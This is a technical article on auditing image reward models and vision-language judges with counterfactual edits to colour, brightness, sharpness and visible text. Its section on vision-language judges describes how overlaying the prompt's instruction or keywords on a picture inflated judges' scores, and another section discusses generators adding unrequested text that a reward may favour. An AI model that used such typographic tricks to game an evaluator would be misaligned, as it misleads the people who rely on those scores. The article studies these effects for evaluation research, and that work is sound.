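# Measuring the biases of image reward models by changing one factor at a time

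## What image reward models are and why they are tested with edited images

An image reward model is a neural network that takes a picture, usually with the text prompt it should illustrate, and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the picture, with higher numbers meaning more. Developers of text-to-image generators need far more judgments than they can practically collect from people, so they use reward models to produce most of them.

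A scorer is any model that gives an image, with or without a prompt, a number for quality or preference. A reward model is a scorer that developers use to evaluate, select or train image generators, and that is either trained on human preferences or used as if it were. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) write such a model as R(I, p), a function that takes an image I and a prompt p and returns one scalar.

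The scalar score comes without an explanation. A portrait may score well because it fits the prompt, is sharp and colourful, or shows a pretty face. To find out which, researchers change one property of the picture, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score changes.

### The scorers

The simplest scorers use CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector in a shared space, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, called CLIP similarity or CLIPScore, measures how well a picture fits a caption. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, without any data on human preferences. It also handles word order poorly. For example, its text encoder tends to conflate a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*).

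LAION's aesthetic predictor is a small linear model that takes CLIP's image vector as input. It doesn't see the prompt, so a picture of a beach gets the same score whether the user asked for a beach or a cellar. It was trained on absolute ratings of single images, some photographs and some generated (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*).

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's text and image encoders but fine-tune them on human choices between images. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) trained PickScore on 583,747 judgments from a web app they built, in which users typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one or declared a tie. The score is the inner product of the text and image vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, uses the same approach with 798,090 choices from hired annotators.

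A two-encoder model combines the picture and the prompt only at the last step, while ImageReward combines them earlier. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from BLIP, another vision-language model, combines its image and text features through cross-attention (a mechanism that lets each part of one input draw on the relevant parts of the other), and adds a small network that outputs the score. MPS, described in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), takes a third input, a list of words that stands for a kind of preference, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics. These words determine which parts of the prompt count, so MPS can give one picture separate scores for aesthetics, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality.

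More recent reward models are built on a full vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2-VL on 1.17 million comparisons, which included real photographs as well as generated pictures. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses the larger Qwen3-VL-8B and gives the scorer information about how far the generator's training has progressed, on the premise that scorers fitted to older generators' pictures misrank pictures from newer ones. It reports 86.7% agreement with human choices on HPSv3's test set, 9.8 points above HPSv3. The Arena reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the largest preference set of the group, about five million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators, which visitors to a public comparison site cast between April 2025 and June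 2026.

Some scorers need no preference data. VQAScore, from Lin and colleagues, gives a visual question-answering model the question "Does this figure show '{text}'?", with the prompt in place of {text}. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Others use a general vision-language model as a judge. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), Ban, Xie and colleagues use a language model to break each prompt into yes/no questions, about 30 per prompt in their benchmark, and the judge answers them for one image at a time. The score is the share of yes answers. If the image contains no dog, every question about the dog's collar counts as a no. The judge they chose for training runs agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of such questions.

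Audits have not kept up with the models listed above. In August 2026, Xu's *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* tested four models, none newer than 2023. In October 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, tested CLIP, the LAION predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 (a revision of HPSv2) and HPSv3. Neither audit tested HPSv3++ or the Arena reward model, and a model with a different foundation and ten times the votes may not share PickScore's biases. The older scorers are still in use, however. The developers of the Arena reward model use PickScore alongside it.

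### How choices become scores

Most reward models learn from pairs. Two images, A and B, answer the same prompt p, and a person picks one. The training rule, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B, given p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A, p) − r(B, p)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A, p) − r(B, p). Equal scores give a 50% predicted chance that a person picks A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training lowers the loss −log P(winner preferred to loser), which is large when the model scores the loser higher, so each vote raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

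The published versions differ in detail. Kirstain and colleagues write the rule as a softmax over two scores, the same formula in other notation, and set the target to one half for ties. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt and split each ranking into pairs. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. It predicts the choice by averaging over both images' distributions, so that pairs on which annotators disagree harm training less.

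The formula uses only the differences between scores for images generated from the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score would not change any predicted choice, so the scale has no natural zero. Each reward model also has its own units. In the audit by Mannering and colleagues, one generated portrait received 0.79 from ImageReward, 20.52 from PickScore, 0.30 from HPSv2.1 and 9.23 from MPS. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that users nevertheless tend to read the scores one image at a time.

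The rule also doesn't account for why voters preferred an image, because a vote records only which image won. If the winners happen to be more saturated than the losers, the model can lower its loss by scoring more saturated images higher, whether the voters cared about saturation or about something correlated with it. *AutoRubric-T2I* lists brightness, contrast, saturation and aesthetic style among the surface features that a generator may exploit when it is trained against such a score.

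High accuracy doesn't rule this out. On prompts outside its training set, PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who tried to guess the same choices and 56.8% for random guessing. These figures measure how often the score agrees with people, but they don't show which features of the images the agreement is based on.

### Where the scores are used

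Developers use scores at nearly every stage of building an image generator, including filtering the training data. The LAION predictor, for example, helped to clean the data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. When Ma and colleagues collected material for HPSv3, they kept only the top 10% of photographs in each category by aesthetic score, so one scorer influenced the training data of another.

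In best-of-n selection, a user generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) uses VQAScore to choose among three to nine images, and Xu and colleagues use ImageReward to choose among 64. Fine-tuning also uses these scores, changing the generator's weights so that its images score higher. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weights fixed and instead adjusts the random noise from which the generator starts.

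Researchers also rank image generators by their average scores, as in the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built on HPSv2. The Arena leaderboard instead ranks generators by people's votes, although those votes are later used to train reward models. If a reward model rewards an irrelevant property, the bias affects all of these uses, and repeated selection or optimisation can amplify it beyond what a single score would suggest.

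### Why high-scoring images are poor evidence

Looking at the highest-scoring images in a collection doesn't reveal what a scorer rewards. An invented example shows why.

An imaginary set of 100 landscape pictures has 50 bright ones and 50 dark ones. Forty of the bright pictures are well composed, compared with only 10 of the dark ones, perhaps because the better photographers went out in better light. Three imaginary scorers start every picture at five points and then add points as follows.

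| Invented scorer | Points for good composition | Points for brightness | Average gap, bright minus dark | Change after brightening one dark picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

All three scorers give the bright pictures an average lead of 1.2 points. For scorer A, the whole lead comes from composition, since 80% of the bright pictures and 20% of the dark ones earn the two extra points. For scorer B, composition plays no part. Under either scorer, the top half of the collection would be mostly bright, well-composed landscapes, so someone looking through it couldn't tell whether composition caused the lead.

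If we brighten a dark picture but leave every tree where it was, composition can't explain any change in the score. The last column is enough to tell the three scorers apart.

Another solution in an example this small is to label the composition of every picture and compare bright with dark among the well-composed ones. That works because the pictures differ only in brightness and composition. Real photographs differ in countless ways that nobody has labelled, and a statistical adjustment can only account for differences that somebody has measured. An edit keeps the other properties the same without anyone having to list them.

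The same difficulty arises with real scorers. On real photographs of faces, Mannering and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between HPSv3's score and people's ratings of attractiveness. They note that correlation and prediction don't yet establish a causal relationship. Better lighting or a more skilful photographer, for example, could also explain the result. They had also edited single facial attributes, which avoids the lighting problem, but the editing model may change some attributes more cleanly than others. They used the photographs as a check on the edits.

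Xu tried both approaches on one set of 54 generated faces. Comparing different pictures, which came from prompts that varied only in the skin tone they named, gave a relation between score and skin tone that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shifting the lightness of the skin within each picture gave a clear response from the LAION predictor. (That response did not carry over to photographs, so a clean comparison on one kind of image is no guarantee about another.)

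### The counterfactual pair

The brightened landscape and its original form a counterfactual pair: two images, or two prompts, meant to differ only in one property. That property is the factor, and the unedited picture is the base image. In the ideal pair everything else is identical, down to the grain of the background. The quantity of interest is the score difference,

r(edited image, p) − r(base image, p),

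with the same prompt on both sides. For a Bradley–Terry reward model this is more than a convenient subtraction. It is the very quantity inside the training rule, the log-odds that a person would pick the edited version over the original, provided the score is on the scale used in training. Scorer C's 0.6 points for brightness, read this way, would mean that the brightened picture wins about 65% of the time.

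Pairs of prompts are easier to make, since the image can stay the same, but harder to interpret. The training rule compares two images under one prompt, so adding the same amount to every score under that prompt would leave the loss unchanged. The votes alone therefore do not determine how scores under different prompts should compare.

In practice, it is hard to change only one factor in an image. Changing one word in a generator's prompt, such as "man" to "woman", usually changes the composition, lighting and pose as well, as Xu notes. Editing an existing picture keeps more of it fixed, but the edit may leave traces, such as clipped colours or a warped background, that can affect the score. Some factors cannot be isolated even in principle. If a picture of a street at night is brightened enough, it stops looking like night, which changes how well it fits the prompt. Changing skin tone is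 also not the same as changing apparent race, which depends heavily on hair and facial features too. Abdel Magid and colleagues decided against using skin tone as a proxy for race partly for this reason.

Researchers have nonetheless built pairs for a wide range of factors. The simplest are colour, brightness, sharpness and text visible in the picture. The Arena reward model's developers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of its training pictures to make its scores more robust to such changes. Other tests change the apparent gender, age, race, skin tone or attractiveness of the people shown, or the style of the whole image. Tests can also vary the prompt's wording, its length or the style it requests. Wu and colleagues found that 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large public collection of user-written prompts, contained the word "artstation", the name of a website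 for artists. They had ChatGPT remove such style words before collecting preferences for HPSv2. ImageReward's training prompts also came from DiffusionDB.

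## Editing pixels directly to change colour, brightness, sharpness or visible text

Editing pixel values directly gives researchers the most control over a counterfactual pair. A short program can make a picture 20% more colourful without moving anything in it, and anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result. But raising saturation can also darken a picture, and brightening can shift its hues. A scorer may then shrink the picture so much that little of the edit remains.

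### One pixel through a saturation change

Computers usually store a pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A terracotta pixel, for example, might have the values (200, 120, 80).

HSV describes the same colour by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), its saturation and its value. Value is the largest of the three numbers divided by 255. Saturation is the gap between the largest and the smallest number, divided by the largest:

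S = (200 − 80) / 200 = 0.6

To raise saturation by half, a program multiplies S by 1.5, which gives 0.9, and converts back to RGB with hue and value unchanged. Red stays at 200, and blue falls to 200 × (1 − 0.9) = 20. Green falls to 80, which keeps it a third of the way from blue to red. The new pixel, (200, 80, 20), is a stronger orange, but it is also darker because green and blue fell while red stayed the same.

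CIELAB is a colour space designed to make distances between colours match the differences people perceive. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two coordinates run from green to red (a*) and from blue to yellow (b*), and the distance from grey, √(a*² + b*²), is the chroma. The terracotta pixel has a lightness of 58.3 and a chroma of 44.5. Multiplying a* and b* by 1.5 raises the chroma to 66.8 without changing the lightness. Converted back to red, green and blue, the pixel is (222, 107, 47), with a higher red value offsetting the darkening from lower green and blue values.

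| Edit | Factor | Values the edit asks for | Values the file can hold | Lightness (L*) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200, 120, 80 | 200, 120, 80 | 58.3 |
| HSV saturation | 1.5 | 200, 80, 20 | 200, 80, 20 | 49.6 |
| HSV saturation | 2 | a saturation of 1.2, above the maximum of 1 | 200, 67, 0 | 47.4 |
| CIELAB chroma | 1.5 | 222, 107, 47 | 222, 107, 47 | 58.3 |
| CIELAB chroma | 2 | 242, 91, −10 | 242, 91, 0 | 58.3 |
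| CIELAB chroma | 2.5 | 260, 69, −63 | 255, 69, 0 | 57.6 |

A scorer that rewards brightness and ignores colour would give a lower score after the HSV edit because the edit darkens the picture, and a careless reader would conclude that the scorer penalises saturation. The CIELAB edit avoids this problem as long as the file format can store the resulting colours.

At a factor of 2, the intended colour would need a negative blue value, so the program stores zero instead, which is called clipping. This reduces the chroma only slightly, to 87.5 instead of the intended 89.0. At a factor of 2.5, red also exceeds its maximum. The chroma then reaches 97 instead of 111, and the hue angle in CIELAB shifts from 52° to 46°, towards red. The edit now changes hue and lightness as well as chroma, and it increases chroma by less than the stated factor.

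Saturation in HSV also has a ceiling. This pixel reaches it at a factor of 1.67, and larger factors have no further effect. In a whole picture, the roof would stop changing while a pale wall next to it kept gaining colour. Lowering saturation rarely causes clipping because it moves colours towards grey. Clipping therefore usually affects the upper half of a sweep more than the lower half, and a study that reports both halves should also give the share of clipped pixels and the average chroma achieved at each dose.

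### Brightness, gamma, hue and sharpness

The simplest way to brighten a picture is to multiply each pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor. At a factor of 1.7, the terracotta pixel should become (340, 204, 136), but clipping limits red to 255. Green and blue still increase by the full factor, so the HSV hue moves from 20° to 34° and saturation drops from 0.6 to 0.47. At 2.3, the clipped pixel is (255, 255, 184), and the roof tile is pale yellow.

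Gamma correction avoids clipping values at the maximum. It rescales each number to lie between 0 and 1 and raises it to a power, which leaves pure black and pure white unchanged and shifts everything in between. With an exponent of 1/1.5, the terracotta pixel becomes (217, 154, 118). Its saturation still falls to 0.46, so a gamma edit washes out colour as it brightens. Programs also differ in whether "gamma 1.5" means an exponent of 1.5, which darkens the picture, or 1/1.5, which brightens it, so a study has to report its formula.

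Contrast edits multiply each pixel's distance from a midpoint, often the picture's average grey, and can clip at both black and white. To change lightness alone, adding a constant to L* in CIELAB is usually cleaner, though very light and very dark colours can still go out of range.

Hue rotation adds an angle to the hue. In HSV this keeps saturation and value constant but not lightness. Fully saturated yellow has an L* of 97 and fully saturated blue one of 32, and HSV gives them the same value. Rotating in the plane of a* and b* keeps both lightness and chroma:

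a*′ = a* cos θ − b* sin θ
b*′ = a* sin θ + b* cos θ

Even rotating the hue at constant lightness and chroma can produce colours outside the displayable range. Half a turn would change the terracotta pixel to a blue with a negative red value. A large rotation also changes what the picture shows, for example by giving people blue skin.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights that follow a bell curve of width σ. At σ = 2 pixels, a white line one pixel wide on a black background drops from 255 to about 51. Sharpening adds the difference between the picture and a blurred copy back to the picture. At a border between a dark area of 40 and a bright area of 240, the blurred copy is near 140 on both sides. Full-strength sharpening therefore gives about 340 on the bright side and −60 on the dark side, so a sharpened picture tends to have thin halos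 along its strongest edges, where values are clipped to 0 or 255.

### Edits to part of a picture

Some factors belong to one region, such as a dress or a face. The program then needs a mask m, a second image that is 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere, and it mixes the two versions pixel by pixel:

result = m × edited + (1 − m) × base

If the mask jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels, the edit leaves a visible outline. Raising L* by 10 inside such a mask creates a step of 10 around the whole region, and a scorer may respond to this cut-out look. Feathering blurs the mask so that it falls gradually. Over a 20-pixel border, the same step becomes half a unit per pixel. However, some hair or background next to a face is then lightened too, and skin near the border is lightened by less than 10. A wider feather hides the edge better but makes the edit less exact. Xu's audit of skin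 lightness depends on this kind of regional edit and also includes hue and blur edits for comparison.

### What reaches the scorer

A scorer's code changes the picture again before passing it to the neural network. CLIP's standard preprocessing, which scorers built on CLIP often inherit, shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels and keeps only the central square. Newer scorers can differ. For example, HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures of varying size and shape.

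Shrinking a picture removes fine edits. Going from 1,024 pixels wide to 224 makes every detail about 4.6 times smaller. A one-pixel blur becomes a blur of about a fifth of a pixel, which the shrinking would have caused anyway. A line of text 20 pixels high becomes about four pixels high, too small to read. Colour and brightness edits that cover large areas mostly survive, because averaging neighbouring pixels roughly preserves their average colour. CLIP's preprocessing also subtracts a fixed number from each colour channel and divides by another. Because these numbers are the same for every picture, this step doesn't undo a brightness edit, whereas normalising each picture by its own average would.

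Cropping can delete an edit. In a picture of 1,344 by 768 pixels, the central square leaves out 288 pixels on each side, a total of 43% of the width. A label in the top left corner lies outside the square, so the scorer receives two identical inputs and the score difference is exactly zero. Someone who didn't check the crop might report that the scorer ignores text.

Cropping and resizing can also add a second change to an edit. A 50-pixel black border around a picture 1,024 pixels square makes the image larger, so resizing it to the original dimensions shrinks everything inside the border by about 9%. The score may then change because of the border or because of the smaller subject. Saving the edited version as JPEG and the base image without compression would also add errors to only the edited version, because JPEG usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

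The researcher can check the edit by saving the preprocessed array that the network receives for each version and measuring the change in chroma, lightness or sharpness between the two. The base image should also go through the full editing program, with the factor set to 1, so that conversions and rounding affect both versions equally.

### Does PickScore prefer muted colours?

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim about the colour preferences of specific reward models. It studied inpainting, in which a generator fills a blanked-out region of a picture, and concluded that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours.

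One study compared reward models without editing any pictures. For each prompt, an inpainting model generated 16 candidate fillings and a reward model scored them. The team paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one and trained the inpainting model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a generator more likely to produce the winners and less likely to produce the losers. They trained a separate generator for each reward model and looked at sample outputs. The generator trained on HPSv2's choices made brighter and busier pictures than the one trained on PickScore's.

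*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the study, measured the difference by having GPT-4 rate the outputs for brightness, composition and colour. For BrushNet, one of the two inpainting models, training on HPSv2's choices led to ratings of 79.2 for brightness, 83.0 for composition and 81.3 for colour, compared with 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6 after training on PickScore's choices. For the other model, FLUX.1 Fill, the ratings differed in the same direction but by much less. The gap in colour was 1.2 points, compared with 10.6 for BrushNet.

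These figures are evidence that the two reward models treat colour differently. They are weaker evidence that PickScore is biased towards muted colours, because the comparison doesn't include an untrained generator. The gap would look the same if PickScore had no colour bias and HPSv2 made colours more vivid.

Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training set and had GPT-4 rate the winners and the losers. In HPSv2's data, winners were ahead by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In PickScore's data, the corresponding differences were 0.006, 0.245 and −0.194. This contrast could well explain why HPSv2 favours vivid pictures, but it doesn't explain PickScore's opposite tendency, although Yuan and colleagues treat it as a natural explanation for both. Voters with almost no average leaning should produce a reward model without one.

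Shen and colleagues also scored each trained generator with the other reward models. Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its average HPSv2 score on one benchmark from 27.51 to 27.32, so the two scorers do conflict there. But the same kind of training raised FLUX.1 Fill's HPSv2 score slightly, from 27.48 to 27.53. Shen and colleagues note that BrushNet's pictures are vibrant to begin with, while FLUX.1 Fill's are plain.

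A direct edit could separate the remaining explanations. The researcher would take fillings from the untrained generators, multiply their chroma by 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4 at constant lightness, and score every version with both reward models under the same prompt. If PickScore rewards muted colours, its score should fall steadily as chroma rises. A constant score would mean that PickScore doesn't respond to chroma, and that the muted look came with something else it rewards, perhaps simpler compositions. The score might also peak at a moderate chroma. Training on such a score would tone down BrushNet's vivid pictures and barely change the plain ones from FLUX.1 Fill, which is roughly the pattern in GPT-4's ratings.

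Neither study ran this chroma sweep, and it would leave some questions open because arithmetic on pixels can't turn a busy composition into a simple one. The Arena reward model's training already includes random colour changes as a precaution and, according to *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, random noise on individual pixels. This jitter makes colour a less reliable clue to which picture won. It would also weaken the model's response to colour where voters really did prefer it, and a chroma sweep would show how much of that response remains.

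### Brightness and text on vision-language judges

Direct edits do exist for general vision-language models that act as judges. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, applied eight kinds of edit, none of them a change of saturation, and measured how the scores of eight judges moved. (LVLM stands for large vision-language model.)

They began with 500 prompts, 100 each for people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. A typical prompt described three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. The team often changed some of the details before the image generator DALL-E 3 drew the picture, so it might draw four flamingos in a rainforest instead. Because of these deliberate mismatches, many pictures fit their original prompts badly. Human annotators gave them an average of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each judge received the original prompt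 and the picture and had to score quality, coherence and relevance from 0 to 5.

Two of the edits changed brightness and gamma. Three wrote text onto the picture: the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the prompt such as "Cat", or the entire instruction. The others added a black border, put hand-drawn boxes around the objects, or applied a beauty filter to people's faces. The table gives the average change in points for five of these edits, calculated from the published averages for the four categories where the team tested all five. It leaves out outdoor scenes, which had no keyword edit.

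| Judge | Unedited | Brightness | Gamma | "Reference Image" | Keyword | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.56 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.36 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01 | +0.03 | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.19 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.36 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
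| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.96 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.75 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 2.95 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.76 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.75 | +0.19 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.88 |

Hwang and colleagues report percentages, which make some effects look larger than they are. The instruction raised LLaVA-1.5's average for animals by 109.6%, but this was an increase from 0.83 to 1.74 points, which is still large on a scale that ends at 5. GPT-4.1, the newest and presumably strongest of the eight judges, moved by about a tenth of a point.

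The brightness and gamma columns need more caution. For each judge and each category, the team tried 16 factors between 0.9 and 2.3 and reported the one with the most impact, using the same pictures to choose the factor and to measure its effect. Some gain is then almost guaranteed, because if the 16 edited averages and the unedited one differ only by chance, the unedited one is highest only once in 17 times. Brightness edits raised the average in 35 of the 40 combinations of judge and category, no more often than this rough benchmark predicts.

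The chosen factors are also evidence against a general preference for bright pictures among the judges. In six of the 40 combinations the factor was below 1, so the "brightness" edit made the picture darker. GPT-4.1-mini gave its best average for people at a factor of 0.9. LLaVA-NEXT's best factors all lay between 2.0 and 2.3, where clipping would be bad enough to have already turned the terracotta roof yellow if the program multiplies stored values in the usual way. Publishing all 16 averages for each judge would have been more informative than publishing only the best one, because together they form a real brightness sweep. Choosing the factor on half of the pictures and reporting the effect on the other half would also have worked.

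The two edits without this tuning had mixed results. The beauty filter raised the scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four. The boxes raised GPT-4o's average by about half a point and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by a tenth of a point.

The evidence for the instruction overlay is much stronger, since it raised the average in all 40 combinations. The team chose the best of five positions for the text, but it did the same for "Reference Image", which raised the average in only 21 combinations and lowered it in 17. Choosing the position therefore can't explain the difference.

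Whether a higher score is wrong depends on the edit. The judges' instructions asked about quality as well as relevance, and brightening a murky picture may improve it. Nobody collected human ratings of the edited versions, so the brightness results don't show whether the judges were biased or were correctly rewarding better pictures. A higher score is harder to defend when the edit only adds the words "three flamingos" to a picture of four.

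Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes only reduced the gain from the instruction overlay from 5.8% to 5.3%, and the gain was 6.0% when the model reasoned step by step. The overlay also affected direct comparisons. DALL-E 3 made a second set of pictures under identical settings, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the two sets, with each pair shown in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set won no more often than the second. The first set won more often in all four after the instruction was added to its pictures.

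All eight judges date from April 2025 or earlier. Developers in 2026 use others, such as the Qwen3.6-27B judge in the Arena team's training runs, and an effect of a tenth of a point on GPT-4.1 is a poor basis for predicting how a newer model responds. The results don't transfer to PickScore either, because the instruction text had a font size of 20. On a picture of DALL-E 3's standard width, CLIP's preprocessing would shrink that text to the four pixels calculated above, which is too small to read.

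### Separating the word from the ink

Writing a word on a picture changes several things at once. It covers part of the scene, adds high-contrast marks that look like letters, introduces a readable word, and repeats something from the prompt. Any of these could move a score. To tell them apart, a test needs at least four edited versions of each base image. For the prompt "a red balloon over a beach", they could be these:

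| Version | What it adds | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank patch of the same area | Covers the same part of the scene | Patch against base image |
| Scrambled letters, "nolabol" | Letter-like marks | Scrambled letters against patch |
| Unrelated word, "furnace" | A readable word | Unrelated word against scrambled letters |
| Prompt's word, "balloon" | A match with the prompt | Prompt's word against unrelated word |

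All three texts should have the same font, size, colour, position and number of letters, and the same patch behind the letters if there is one. The scrambled version must not spell anything by accident. "Cat" is a bad choice because its letters also make "act". It helps to use several unrelated words per picture, in case one of them happens to suit the scene.

The last comparison matters most for a reward model. A scorer can respond more to "balloon" than to "furnace" only if it recognises the word and relates it to the prompt. Researchers call the use of written words to mislead an image model a typographic attack. A difference between scrambled letters and the patch would suggest a cruder bias towards text of any kind, possibly because posters and covers did well among the training images.

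Hwang and colleagues' edits cover part of this scheme. The keyword and the label "Reference Image" had the same font size, so comparing their effects gives a rough idea of how much the match with the prompt contributes. For LLaVA-1.5, the label raised the score by 0.20 points and the keyword by 0.18, so repeating the prompt added nothing. For GPT-4o, the label lowered the score by 0.04 points and the keyword raised it by 0.05. The keyword had the clearest advantage with LLaVA-NEXT, raising the score by 0.22 points, against 0.05 for the label. However, the label isn't neutral, because the team chose it to suggest that the picture is an authentic reference. It is also longer than most keywords. The team didn't test scrambled text or a blank patch.

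### Removing the text and scoring again

The test also works in reverse, starting from pictures that already contain text. Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) built *TikZero*, which turns captions into scientific figures by writing programs in the drawing language TikZ. They measured how well each figure matched its caption with CLIPScore, using encoders from SigLIP, a model related to CLIP. An older type of system, AutomaTikZ, scored higher than TikZero, and they suspected this was mainly because it copied more words from the caption into the figure.

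To find out, they replaced every letter of the visible text with the one 13 places further along the alphabet (the ROT13 cipher) and calculated CLIPScore again. For example, "balloon" becomes "onyybba". The drawing still has labels with the same number of letters, but they no longer match the caption.

| System | CLIPScore × 100, original text | CLIPScore × 100, enciphered text | Share that remains |
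|---|---|---|---|
| TikZero, trained with cosine distance | 10.1 | 7.2 | 72% |
| TikZero, trained with squared error | 10.6 | 8.2 | 78% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 51% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 42% |

AutomaTikZ v2's CLIPScore was more than five points above those of both TikZero versions when the text was readable, but fell between them when the text was enciphered. Enciphering the text also reduced GPT-4o's lead over TikZero+, the strongest version of the new system, from 7.6 points to 1.8. CLIPScore therefore mostly measured readable text in these comparisons.

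That isn't necessarily an error, because labels help make a scientific figure good. Human researchers' figures for the same captions kept 50.8% of their score, close to TikZero+ and AutomaTikZ v2. GPT-4o kept a smaller share, and Belouadi and colleagues suggest that it may copy too much from captions. Yet when annotators picked the figures that fitted a caption best and worst, GPT-4o came first with 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, well ahead of TikZero+ at 0.03, so its advantage wasn't just an artifact of CLIPScore. The same annotators placed AutomaTikZ v2 only slightly above TikZero, at −0.18 and −0.25, so CLIPScore seems to have exaggerated the small difference between those two.

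The cipher keeps letter-like marks on the page but removes both the readable words and their match with the caption, so it doesn't show which loss lowered the score. Replacing the labels with unrelated real words would separate the two. The share of the score that remains is also unreliable when the original score is low. An earlier version of AutomaTikZ kept 75% of its score, but that was a drop from only four points to three.

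### Unrequested text in generated pictures

If a reward model gives points for visible text, a generator trained on it might start to add text nobody asked for. *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in the outputs of several generators. The researchers gave the generators prompts that neither requested nor forbade text and counted the pictures in which a text detector found a word from the prompt.

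The base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, produced 21 such pictures. DiffusionOPD, a version of it trained with three specialised teacher models at once, produced 218. Wang and colleagues' own system, StepX-OPD, was trained with the same teachers by a different procedure and produced 94. A variant of StepX-OPD produced 84.

These counts come from observing what generators draw, not from editing pictures and comparing their scores. One of the three teachers had specialised in PickScore, another in rendering text correctly, and the third in drawing the right objects. The text teacher is at least as plausible a source of the stray words as the PickScore teacher. Showing that PickScore is responsible would require counting words in the outputs of the PickScore teacher alone, and running the four-version text test on PickScore itself with letters large enough to stay legible after the resizing.

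The Arena team reports the related problem that some reward models can encourage garbled text the prompt didn't request. Its training setup includes a detector that cancels any positive preference reward when it finds such text. If garbled text matches nothing in the prompt but still raises the reward, the scorer can't be responding only to matching words. Comparing scrambled letters with a blank patch would test for this. Alternatively, the generator may have misspelled words from the prompt, and the scorer may have rewarded the letters that were correct.

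## Editing with generative models to change people, objects or style

Turning a man into a woman or a photograph into a watercolour requires a generative model, because pixel arithmetic can make only simpler changes, such as lightening a face. The model redraws some or all of the picture, so things that were meant to stay the same may also change. The methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

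### Regenerating the picture with one word changed

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture, so an obvious way to make a pair of images to compare is to keep the seed and change one word of the prompt.

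The swap usually changes other things too, as Xu notes. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder gives each word a vector that also depends on the words before it. If "female" replaces "male" in "a male doctor in a hospital", the vectors for "doctor" and "hospital" change too. The new vectors alter the first step, and each later step starts from an altered result, so the differences can grow. Both pictures often share a rough arrangement of light and dark areas, which comes largely from the noise, but the details can differ anywhere.

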